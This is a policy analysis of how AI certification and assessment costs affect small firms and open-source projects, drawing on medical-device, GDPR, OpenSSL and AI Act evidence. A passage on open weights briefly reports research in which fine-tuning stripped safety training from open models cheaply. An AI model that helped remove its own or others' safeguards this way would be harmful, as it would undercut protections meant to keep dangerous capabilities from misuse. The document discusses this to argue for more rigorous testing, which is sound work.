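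Both trade groups have an interest in the result, and the data on withdrawals are weak. Nobody has a reliable count of the devices on sale before the change. Manufacturers also drop products that are old or sell poorly, and the pandemic disrupted supply chains. The European Commission concluded that it couldn't yet credibly estimate how far the regulations had reduced availability. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn of supply interruptions that could endanger patients. They had sent only about 40 such notices, roughly a third of them for devices with no alternative.

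The evidence therefore supports the second step of the argument better than the third. Small manufacturers have probably found it harder to stay in the market, and the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) calls compliance costs "disproportionate and unevenly distributed". But large manufacturers also cut products, and the withdrawal figures don't show who gained their customers.

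The European Commission's December 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* is meant to reduce the burden while keeping notified bodies. Its main measures include lower risk classes for some devices, more predictable timetables and an end to automatic recertification every five years, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The proposal would also remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk category, according to Medical Device Network, but Fernlight's X-ray software would still need to meet the medical-device rules. In late November 2026, the European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

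### What American device approvals show

Ariel Dora Stern, an economist then at Harvard Business School, found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval took 7.2 months (34%) longer for the first medical device of its kind than for later ones. She estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of what a company spends to bring a new high-risk device to market. Her data ran from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

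The wait seems to come from unclear requirements rather than new technology. Approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, but they fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. The first company to apply in a new category apparently had to work out with the FDA what evidence would be enough, and later applicants could learn from the result. The first firms to take casino cameras to a notified body may be in the same position if the EU's standards are still missing.

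Small firms were less likely to be first with a new kind of device. Private companies with revenue below $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the truly new ones, Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports. This is consistent with delay hurting firms with less money, but doesn't prove it, since small firms may avoid new categories for other reasons, such as the cost of research. Many of these firms are also far larger than a five-person AI company.

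*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closer to showing cause and effect. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. Rogers compared the types it moved with similar ones it didn't, before and after each change. For the 12 types that went from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and new devices rose by 140% or more. In an industry survey that Rogers cites, the average cost of getting a device through FDA review was $75 million in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one.

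Newcomers responded most. The number of firms submitting their first device rose by 600%, though only from about 0.1 to 0.7 firms a year per device type. Among firms with the least experience of FDA procedures, new device submissions rose by about 850%, compared with 50% among the most experienced. The smallest firms also increased their patenting most. When devices moved from the middle regulatory class to the lowest, new entry rose by 72% and the price of medical procedures using them fell by 32%.

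After devices moved out of the strictest class, serious incidents did not change consistently, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose. After devices moved to the lowest class, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes this partly to lawsuits, because manufacturers in the lowest class could no longer defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance.

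This is strong evidence that heavy approval costs can keep small and inexperienced firms out, but much weaker evidence for exempting AI, because the FDA chose established devices that it already considered relatively safe. Rogers estimates that safety gets worse after reclassification unless the type of device has been on the market for about 30 years, if it starts in the strictest class, or 63 years, if it starts in the middle one, and no large language model is close to that old.

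### Apps and websites after GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is closer to AI regulation in another way, because it applies to software firms that had never dealt with a safety regulator. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the law, and find that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, they estimate that users' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run.

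Many of the lost apps may have been abandoned projects that nobody missed, but the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. The remaining apps became less intrusive, and the estimated loss to users doesn't account for that benefit. The headline figures also don't show whether large developers gained at the expense of small ones.

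*Privacy & Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, examines which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share.

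The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators were watching most closely. A separate study, *European privacy law and global markets for data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that most vendors lost share while Google gained. These two studies give the best support for the third step of the argument, at least for a time and in one part of the market.

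After GDPR, websites that worried about breaking the law may have kept Google and dropped small vendors because they knew Google better, rather than because of the vendors' compliance costs. The same could happen in AI if hospitals and employers respond to new duties by buying only from well-known companies. GDPR also didn't require vendors to get a certificate before sale, so these studies can't show what effect compulsory assessment would have had.

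### Do thresholds and computing costs settle the matter?

Supporters of American frontier bills can answer that small firms don't have to pay, because the audit requirements cover only large developers. Few newcomers can already afford the computing needed to train the most advanced models. A $600,000 audit is 0.06% of the $1 billion that a developer must have spent on AI before the FRONTIER Act would require one.

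This is a good reply for audits, even for a company just below the threshold. With a 20% margin, the company would need $3 million in extra sales to cover a $600,000 audit, so in theory it might limit its growth to stay exempt. Under a $500 million revenue threshold, those extra sales are 0.6% of revenue. The share is much larger under the FRONTIER Act, whose revenue test averages less than $17 million a year, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid an audit.

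The argument that expensive computing already keeps out most newcomers is weaker for licensing, because waiting for a licence can cost far more than the assessment. A laboratory with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month would use up a third of its money in a four-month wait, while a richer competitor could keep selling its existing models. The delay also matters because the few newcomers who can afford the computing are the ones most likely to challenge the leaders.

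A law that set its threshold by computing power alone would cover more developers as computing got cheaper, gradually including companies that legislators never meant to regulate. A revenue test helps to exempt small firms from the heaviest duties.

### Can a certificate win customers?

A hospital that has never heard of Fernlight may reject its software without looking at it. A certificate from a respected assessor gives the hospital a reason to look, which a famous competitor needs less. Assessment could therefore make it easier for some small firms to enter the market, even though it costs them money.

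A firm with €150,000 in sales and a 20% margin makes €30,000, which is too little to pay BSI's €40,595. The firm would break even if the certificate raised its sales by just over 35%. Such an increase seems plausible for a firm selling to cautious hospitals, but less so for one whose customers choose mainly on price.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares American and European rules on medical devices. Testing can reduce buyers' uncertainty, but it can also delay new products and make it more expensive to enter the market. According to an LSE article on the research, the US required a large randomised trial for cardiac stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery, while Europe often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial. Grennan and Town found patterns suggesting that doctors learned something valuable from the stricter American tests.

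A certificate only helps if buyers trust it. Some manufacturers told the European Commission that the new device rules make the CE marking more credible and reduce their legal risks. But fewer than 20% of participants in its public consultation thought the rules contributed significantly to trust in the system, though people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Rogers's results also suggest that, for established devices, strict approval cost newcomers more than they gained from any reassurance it gave buyers. Buyers have less experience with AI, so they may value a certificate more.

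A firm can get this benefit from voluntary certification too. Fernlight could buy a certificate if it expected enough extra sales, and a competitor with loyal customers could go without one. The case for making certification compulsory therefore has to rest mainly on harm that buyers don't take into account.

### Harm to other people

When a casino camera mistakes an ordinary customer for a banned gambler, the harm falls on the customer rather than the firm that made the camera. Job applicants are likewise harmed when they are rejected because of errors in recruitment software they didn't choose. If a firm can afford to sell its product only because other people bear the harm from its mistakes, its exit from the market isn't necessarily a loss.

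Whether society loses when the cost of an assessment drives a firm out of business depends more on how much harm its product does than on the firm's size. Suppose a camera firm makes €30,000 a year, casinos get another €20,000 of value beyond what they pay, and the untested cameras do €80,000 of harm. Society is better off without the cameras, because the harm exceeds the €50,000 benefit. If the cameras did only €5,000 of harm, a €40,595 assessment would cost about eight times the harm it could prevent, and society would be worse off if the firm closed.

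Small firms usually have fewer users and so fewer people to harm, which is a reason for lighter rules unless their product could do enormous damage in a single incident. Lawsuits also deter small firms less, because they can go bankrupt instead of paying. In Rogers' data, the safety improvements after deregulation were concentrated among larger manufacturers. Rogers suggests requiring small manufacturers to carry insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check them.

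### Small firms that build on large models

Exemptions for small developers of frontier models don't help the recruitment firm or the camera firm, because the EU classifies their systems by use. The high cost of training a frontier model doesn't affect them either, since they can rent or download one. Cheap access to a good model makes assessment a larger part of their costs. BSI's €40,595 fee is 24% of the development cost of a €170,000 system, but 81% if a ready-made model cuts that cost to €50,000.

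The main obstacle may be a lack of regulatory knowledge. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software*, a review of research on medical software, found that not knowing the rules can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market. Fernlight can rent an excellent model in an afternoon, but learning to write a technical file that a notified body will accept takes longer. In the European Commission's survey of notified bodies, 71% said more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate.

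These firms also depend on a supplier that may compete with them. Suppose a large AI company sells its own recognition cameras and withdraws its old model every six months, forcing the camera firm to switch each time. An update cost €14,156 in the BSI example, so the camera firm would pay €28,312 a year and need about €142,000 in extra sales to cover it. The large company could raise its rival's costs this way without lobbying anyone. It might also have good reasons to retire an old model, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that it intended to harm the camera firm.

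## Why assessment fits open-source projects badly

The camera firm can at least add the cost of its certificate to the price of its cameras. An open-source project gives its work away, often has no company behind it, and may not know who its users are. Even a free assessment would fit it badly, because the procedure is designed for one applicant who submits one product and stays responsible for it afterwards.

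Small groups do a lot of the work on open-source AI. In 2023, individuals owned nine of the twenty most popular generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and large technology companies owned two, according to EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. EleutherAI began as an informal group of researchers who wanted to build a public language model. BigScience, another project, brought together more than 1,200 researchers for a year to train BLOOM, a multilingual model, on a French public supercomputer.

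### Who would sign the application?

Suppose forty volunteers in a dozen countries train a language model called Heron on computing time from a university. Suppose also that the law requires an outside certificate before anyone publishes such a model, and that the procedure resembles the EU's Annex VII. (Neither the EU nor the United States has such a law.)

The application form asks for the provider's name, and Heron doesn't have one. A volunteer could sign, but would then have to keep the technical file for ten years and answer for any mistakes in it. Someone who spent a few weekends cleaning training data has little reason to accept that responsibility. The volunteers could set up a foundation to sign for them, but somebody would have to run it.

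Heron must then pay the fee, but it has no sales to cover it. If it receives €12,000 a year in donations, the example fee of €32,476 for a micro firm would use up almost three years of donations.

Documentation may be the easy part of an assessment for open-source projects. EleutherAI published a detailed account of the Pile, its 800-gigabyte training dataset, along with the code it used to train and test its models. Assessors and the public can read this material freely, whereas an assessor of a closed model might have to negotiate for it. When the Lensa app produced sexualised pictures of women, for example, a reporter searched the open dataset behind its image model and found pictures that made such output more likely.

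Frequent releases are harder to deal with. If the assessment takes four months and Heron's volunteers publish an improvement every month, the certificate describes a model that is four versions old. EleutherAI's Pythia project released 16 language models with 154 snapshots of each, taken at different stages of training so that researchers could study how models learn. Assessing all 2,464 versions at the example price of €40,595 each would cost about €100 million. A sensible regulator would treat Pythia as one family, but would still need a rule for deciding when a new version belongs to the same family.

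Suppose Heron passes, and three months later a researcher finds that it gives dangerous advice about medicines when it answers in Portuguese. A company that runs its model on its own servers could correct the fault for everyone at once. Heron's volunteers can publish a corrected version and take down the old one, but they have no list of the people who downloaded it and no way to make them update.

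### The fine-tuned copy

A two-person company, Inkwell, downloads Heron and fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 20,000 marked school essays. Inkwell sells the result to schools as a marking assistant.

Heron's certificate is weak evidence about Inkwell's copy, since fine-tuning changes the weights. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new examples are harmless and nobody intends any damage. Inkwell therefore needs its own tests. It can reuse Heron's documentation, but the volunteers don't know that Inkwell exists, so they won't tell it when they find a fault.

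Suppose a stranger merges Inkwell's model with another one and posts the merged model under a false name. A law that holds the original developer responsible would make Inkwell's forty volunteers answer for work they have never seen. Holding whoever modifies a model responsible is fairer, but an authority may never find the stranger.

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that many technology bills assume a single company develops a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. Slater wants to match each person's duties to what that person knows and controls, rather than exempt open projects altogether. On this view, Heron's volunteers would test and document what they publish, and Inkwell would be responsible for how well it marks essays.

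### OpenSSL and the code nobody could change

The closest precedent is OpenSSL, a free cryptography library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. US federal agencies may protect sensitive information only with cryptographic modules that have been validated under the FIPS 140 standard. The supplier pays an accredited laboratory to test the module. The US standards agency NIST and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

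OpenSSL's developers couldn't pay for this from sales, so they depended on organisations that needed the certificate themselves.

| Module | Certificate | Backers included | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First module | January 2006; withdrawn that July; a revised module passed in February 2007 | A US Defense Department medical-supply programme and Hewlett-Packard | About five years from the start of the work |
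| 2.0 | June 2012 | DARPA, a US defence research agency | More than a year |
| 3.0 | August 2022 | Oracle and VMware | About eleven months after submission, and six years after the project announced a replacement for 2.0 |

The withdrawal of the OpenSSL module's validation in 2006 followed questions about how the module interacted with outside software. A commercial supplier would have faced the same questions but had a budget for answering them. Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validations for years, wrote in 2014 that the foundation behind the project, which relied mainly on consulting income, typically received about $2,000 a year in donations.

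The certificate covered only the exact source code that had been approved, and users had to build it by prescribed steps. A company that altered the module for its own product needed further approval or its own certificate. For a time, users of version 2.0 had to order the code on a CD by post to follow the approved procedure fully.

These rules delayed a certified fix for a security flaw in OpenSSL. In November 2007 the project disclosed that its validated module produced random numbers that were far too predictable, which can let an attacker guess secret keys. A mistake in a self-test that the module ran for FIPS caused the flaw. The developers could correct it quickly, but the corrected module didn't get its certificate until February 2008, so until then agencies had no version that was both fixed and certified.

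In 2013 OpenSSL's developers found that one of the random-number generators in the 2.0 module had passed validation even though it had never worked outside testing. They decided not to repair it, partly because any change to the module would be expensive, and removed it instead. Few people missed the generator, Dual EC, because it was widely suspected of containing a back door for American intelligence. Heartbleed, the most famous flaw in OpenSSL, was outside the module, in code the certificate did not cover.

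The 2.0 module worked only with an old series of OpenSSL, whose free security updates ended in December 2019. For more than two and a half years after that, while they waited for version 3.0, users who needed a certificate had to pay for extended support, buy another module or run software without updates.

A few organisations paid for OpenSSL's certificates because they needed cryptography that the government would accept, and everyone could then use the module. EleutherAI's paper mentions open models for Basque and the Nordic languages, but a defence agency seems unlikely to pay to certify those.

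AI would also be harder to validate than OpenSSL. Encryption with a given key and message has one right answer, so a laboratory can check it exactly, while a language model's answers vary. OpenSSL's developers could put the validated part in a separate file and keep updating the rest. Nobody can do this reliably with a language model, because fine-tuning it to mark essays may alter how it answers questions about poisons.

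Volunteers could legally publish OpenSSL without FIPS validation, which was a large advantage for them, even though they lost government users when they did.

### What the AI Act exempts

Open-source groups tried to prevent such problems while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. In 2023 EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future made five requests:

1. Define AI components clearly.
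2. Confirm that building open components together, and sharing them in public repositories, doesn't bring developers under the Act.
3. Have the AI Office work with the open-source community.
4. Let researchers do limited tests in real-world conditions under the research exception.
5. Make the duties for large general models proportionate, with separate treatment for open projects.

The groups accepted that openness alone wouldn't make AI safe and that the law should set standards and make someone liable for harm. Stability AI, the start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, gave a similar warning in *Grassroots innovation in open models*, welcoming the promises about open-source components in the draft's preamble but cautioning that the Act could still stifle open models by accident.

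The final Act granted much of the second and fifth requests, although its exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk systems or those with certain transparency duties. Its preamble states that putting a component in an open repository doesn't count as making money from it. The fourth request largely failed because the research exception doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which has separate rules under the Act.

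For general-purpose models, the exemption covers some duties and not others. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the division:

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and for firms that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Safety and security | Does not apply | Applies |

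The provider must also publish a summary of the training data in both cases.

Volunteer models are unlikely to reach the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

BLOOM was one of the largest open collaborations of its time, yet training it took about one twenty-sixth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It had 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations.

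Inkwell benefits much less from the exemption. Scoring exams is a high-risk use, so Inkwell's marking assistant has to meet the full requirements even if it's free. Inkwell can do the assessment itself, and fine-tuning Heron doesn't make it Heron's provider. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, that generally happens only if a modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model, and fine-tuning on 20,000 essays uses a tiny fraction of that.

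But exempting Heron can make Inkwell's assessment more expensive. Heron's volunteers don't have to document the model for companies that build on it. If they have written little down, Inkwell must find out for itself what the model does.

The exemption also limits how a project can earn money. According to the Act's preamble, a component loses the exemption if the developer charges for it or makes money from it in other ways, such as by selling technical support. OpenSSL's foundation paid its developers largely by selling support and consulting. If Heron's volunteers did the same, they might take on new duties just as they first had some money to pay for them.

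The Commission also doesn't treat a model as open source if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use. BLOOM's licence permits commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses, so it is arguable whether BLOOM counts as open source.

### Lighter duties for stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, handles shared responsibility better. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity and creates what Slater calls a lighter regime for "open-source software stewards". Most of the Act's duties start in December 2027.

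A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that supports an open-source project over the long term without being the manufacturer of a product. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain serious problems to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. A company that sells a product containing the open-source software has all of a manufacturer's duties, which include checking the components it uses and telling a component's maintainers about any vulnerability it finds.

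The Cyber Resilience Act also lets some open-source manufacturers avoid an outside assessment. A company that sells a firewall normally needs one, but if the firewall is open source, the company may do the assessment itself as long as it publishes the technical documentation. Public scrutiny then partly replaces the outside assessment, although there is no guarantee that anyone competent will read the documentation.

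The AI Act has no category for stewards. If it did, a foundation could take responsibility for Heron's security policy and incident reports without becoming liable for Inkwell's marking. Such a category would work less well for a model that people misuse directly, because there would be no downstream manufacturer to take on the remaining duties.

### How American bills have changed

California legislators confronted the problem of modified copies in 2024 while debating SB 1047, a bill on very large models. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which nobody can do with weights on other people's computers. Amendments limited this duty to copies under the developer's control. They also made anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the new version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

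An amendment to California's age-verification law gives open-source projects more complete relief. As Slater describes it, the original law required operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps. Some versions of Linux have no central accounts where volunteers could add this feature. Legislators exempted distributors whose licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify the software, and made clear that the law didn't cover mere components. The amendment's wording could serve as a model for rules on AI testing, which the law itself doesn't address.

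Proposals in Congress became less protective of projects without money between June and July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have covered a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. The lowest tier of the July FRONTIER Act has no revenue test, so it would also cover a non-profit that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That tier may not affect volunteer projects for years, since BLOOM used less than half a percent of that amount.

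According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the June draft also included extra support for people who maintain critical open-source software, as well as studies of the security of model weights and open-source infrastructure.

### The open-weight letter

The American debate then moved from the cost of assessment to whether companies should be free to publish weights at all. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July 2026. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026).

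The letter argues that open weights create competition, let customers keep control of their own data, and let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices. On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask for wider access to computing, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and warn against "premature restrictions on open models".

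The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It offers no procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish, and it favors protections that respond to harm already demonstrated. That is reasonable for a model whose failures do little damage, but not for one that could help someone start an epidemic, because demonstrating that harm would itself be a disaster.

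Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent the American government from banning or limiting open weights on safety grounds. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the result. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents computers to people who use those models.

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest companies that hadn't signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sold closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic didn't. Their signatures are evidence that not every closed developer wants to restrict open competitors. But signing is easy, and a company can support open weights in general while lobbying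 for rules that make them impractical.

### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight release?

Critics of the SAFE AI Act claim that the December discussion draft would end the release of open-weight models, the outcome the letter warned against. That is an overstatement for most models, because the bill is about frontier AI. Both Heron and Inkwell's copy of Heron would be far below the frontier.

Even under the tests, standards and blocking power that Hashim and colleagues describe, a developer whose frontier model passed could still publish its weights. The sponsors' November announcement, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, doesn't mention open weights.

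The critics have a stronger case about the standards, which the government would write later. If these required a developer to monitor how people use its model, or to be able to switch it off, no open-weight model could meet them. SB 1047 had this problem until legislators amended it. Similarly, the emergency power to stop a dangerous model would do little about copies people had already downloaded, so officials may prefer to refuse to allow its release.

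The draft's liability for unintended actions could discourage developers from releasing open models even if the standards allowed it. Suppose 10,000 organisations run copies of an open model, and each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $1 million in damage. The expected cost is $100,000 a year. It rises to $1 million if 100,000 organisations run the model, but the developer still earns nothing from downloads. A company that sells access can raise its price or cut off a careless customer. The effect on open developers would depend on whether they were liable for copies that other people had changed or run without precautions.

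Congress could settle much of this by amending the draft to limit monitoring and shutdown duties to copies the developer controls, and to make whoever modifies or runs a model liable for what they add. Without such clauses, the draft doesn't ban open-weight frontier models, but it doesn't protect them either.

### Release can't be undone

The difficulties of assessing an open model are also reasons to test it more carefully before release. If a fault in a hosted model causes $10,000 of harm a day, a company that finds it after 30 days can switch off the model and limit the total to $300,000. With open weights, the harm continues until users update, and people who misuse the model on purpose have no reason to update.

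Users can also remove safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then one of Meta's largest open-weight models, with one graphics processor and less than $200. Testing only whether an open model refuses dangerous requests is therefore almost useless. The assessor has to test what the model can do after someone has tried to make it more dangerous.

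Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it deliberately trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then compared it with other models. This work needed specialists, computing power and data on dangerous subjects, so it is far harder for volunteers to repeat than a test made up of a list of questions.

Filtering the training data may provide a longer-lasting safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text related to biological threats before training a model. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. It could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering isn't a complete defence. But an assessor could check how a developer filtered its data, and the result would still be useful after release.

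The letter's defence of openness is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. If an attacker uses an open model to find a hole in a web browser, the browser's developers can use the same model to find and close it. Defending against a pathogen is harder because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The harm a release adds also depends on what people can already download. Blocking a model that is no more capable than those already available would do little good. The first model with a new and dangerous ability should face the strictest test.

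### Volunteers, start-ups and large firms

Many of the leading open-weight models come from companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for an audit is $300,000, which equals 25 years of donations for a project that receives $12,000 a year but is trivial for any of these companies. Exempting all open-weight models would save large companies money they don't need, and would also exempt the models most likely to be dangerous. The AI Act avoids this by withdrawing its exemption from models with systemic risk.

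Large companies still have a legitimate objection to rules they can't meet however much they spend, such as a duty to recall copies that people have already downloaded. But they can afford the tests, and if they make a model capable enough to be dangerous, there is little reason to regulate them less strictly because the model is free to download.

A start-up that publishes a model and earns money from hosting or support may look like an open-source project to its users and an ordinary business to a regulator. It can pay something for an assessment, but it can't easily wait a year for the result. Inkwell has reason to want both an exemption, because it wants Heron to stay free, and some duties, because it wants reliable documentation from Heron's volunteers.

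For volunteers, time and legal responsibility may matter more than the fee. If a philanthropist paid for Heron's assessment, someone would still have to sign the forms, answer the assessor's questions for several months and take the blame for any mistakes. A rule that ended their legal responsibility once they had tested and documented what they published would help them more than a discount.

They also have the least say in how legislators write the rules. Slater notes that open-source developers got California to change its law by supplying technical and legal expertise, which many projects lack. EleutherAI signed the open-weight letter along with Amazon and Google, but the letter is about access, competition and American leadership, and doesn't cover who would sign for a project like Heron.

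## Ways to reduce or shift the cost

Some remedies only shift the cost of an assessment, while others reduce it. If a notified body gives the camera firm a discount, the body's staff still spend nine days on the assessment, and somebody else has to pay for them. A ready-made test might cut the nine days to six, which saves money for everyone. Many remedies of both kinds still leave Heron's volunteers with nobody to sign the form.

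### Sparing developers below a line

The simplest remedy is a threshold below which developers have lighter duties or none. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, describes four things a threshold can be based on.

| What the law measures | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | US firms with up to 10 staff needn't keep certain injury logs | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models |
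| The cost of the model | The EU's 10²⁵ operations | Before training | Says little about how people will use the model |
| What the model can do | A US limit on lead in children's products | After training | Needs a test that people agree on |
| Its impact | Stricter EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Comes too late to require checks before release |

New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers based on how much they spent on computing, but amendments replaced that test with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. The change could exempt a laboratory that spends heavily on computing but has little revenue.

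Capable models that are cheap to train can fall below thresholds based on computing or company size. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones when it came out in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier for BLOOM, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites DeepSeek as a reason to avoid general measures of company size, and recommends using training compute, if at all, only as a first filter.

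Developers can also improve a model without much new training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists four ways to do this: extensive fine-tuning, learning from another model, enlarging an existing model, and using more computing when the model answers. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by counting a developer's later fine-tuning toward its compute threshold. But every regime surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) counts only the computing used in training, so none places a duty on a developer for the computing a model uses afterwards.

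A threshold is also weak if developers decide for themselves whether they are above it. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software, but employers have wide discretion over whether their software counts. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18, but they couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

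Testing in two stages would catch more of the models that need a full audit. Suppose 40 developers pass a low computing threshold and each takes a €20,000 screening test, which sends five of them to a €300,000 audit. The total is €2.3 million, compared with €12 million for auditing all 40. The saving depends on an accurate screening test, and the test could miss a model that performs below its true ability. Officials can correct some of a threshold's errors case by case. In the EU, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a risky model below the threshold, and Brundage and colleagues suggest letting expert regulators quickly exempt harmless models above a threshold.

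Costs still jump when a firm crosses a size threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softens one such jump by extending several kinds of relief to small mid-caps, broadly firms with fewer than 750 staff. The trade group ACT had lobbied for this in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) because it expects many members to outgrow the SME definition long before they have a large company's compliance staff. The new tier moves part of the jump to larger firms, which can better afford it. A law could also phase in duties over two or three years after a firm crosses the threshold.

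Thresholds lower the total cost because assessors do less work, and they especially suit projects with no revenue. However, nobody checks the exempt developers, which is acceptable only if their products can do little harm.

### Fees that depend on size

The FDA goes much further than BSI in its discounts for small firms. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists these fees for the year to September 2027:

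| Charge | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| De novo request, for new kinds of lower-risk device | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| 30-day notice of a manufacturing change | $10,188 | $5,094 |
| Annual registration | $13,785 | $13,785 |

Most of the FDA's small-business fees for medical devices are a quarter of the standard fee. A firm qualifies if it and its affiliates have gross receipts below $100 million, and one below $30 million may pay nothing for its first premarket application, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026).

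If BSI gave the same 75% discount on the €40,595 assessment, a micro firm would pay €10,149 instead of €32,476. With a 20% margin, it would need sales of about €51,000 to cover the fee, rather than €162,000.

Even the FDA's fees aren't proportional to size. For a premarket approval, they work out as follows:

| Firm's annual receipts | Fee | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million, first application, with waiver | $0 | 0% |
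| $20 million, later application | $159,183 | 0.80% |
| $99 million | $159,183 | 0.16% |
| $101 million | $636,732 | 0.63% |
| $1 billion | $636,732 | 0.06% |

A firm that grows from $99 million to $101 million pays $477,549 more for the same review. Annual registration has no reduced rate, so a very small firm pays almost twice as much to register as to file a 510(k). The FDA can waive the registration fee for small businesses in financial hardship, though not in their first year.

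RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* explains that the FDA sets its fees to meet a revenue target, so larger companies have to make up what small firms don't pay. The FDA can do this because applicants for most of these reviews can't get them from anyone else. If BSI raised its prices for large clients to fund a 75% discount, those clients could move to a notified body with fewer small clients. Steep discounts are therefore much easier for a single public agency to offer than for competing private assessors.

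Fee discounts and waivers reduce only the fee. In the industry survey that Rogers cites, taking a medical device through the FDA's strictest review cost $75 million on average, and the small-business discount saves less than 1% of that. A fee waiver would help Heron, but its volunteers would still have to prepare the application.

Lower fees for small developers needn't weaken the assessment if another source covers the rest of the assessor's costs. Otherwise, the assessor loses money on every small client and has a reason to rush the work.

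### Vouchers and public money

A government can pay the assessor directly or give developers vouchers to spend at any accredited assessor. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tried something similar from 2023, when it offered some small charities and legal-aid firms free certification under the Cyber Essentials scheme, with about 20 hours of expert help. For AI developers too, the help may be more useful than the free certification, because preparation often costs more than the certificate.

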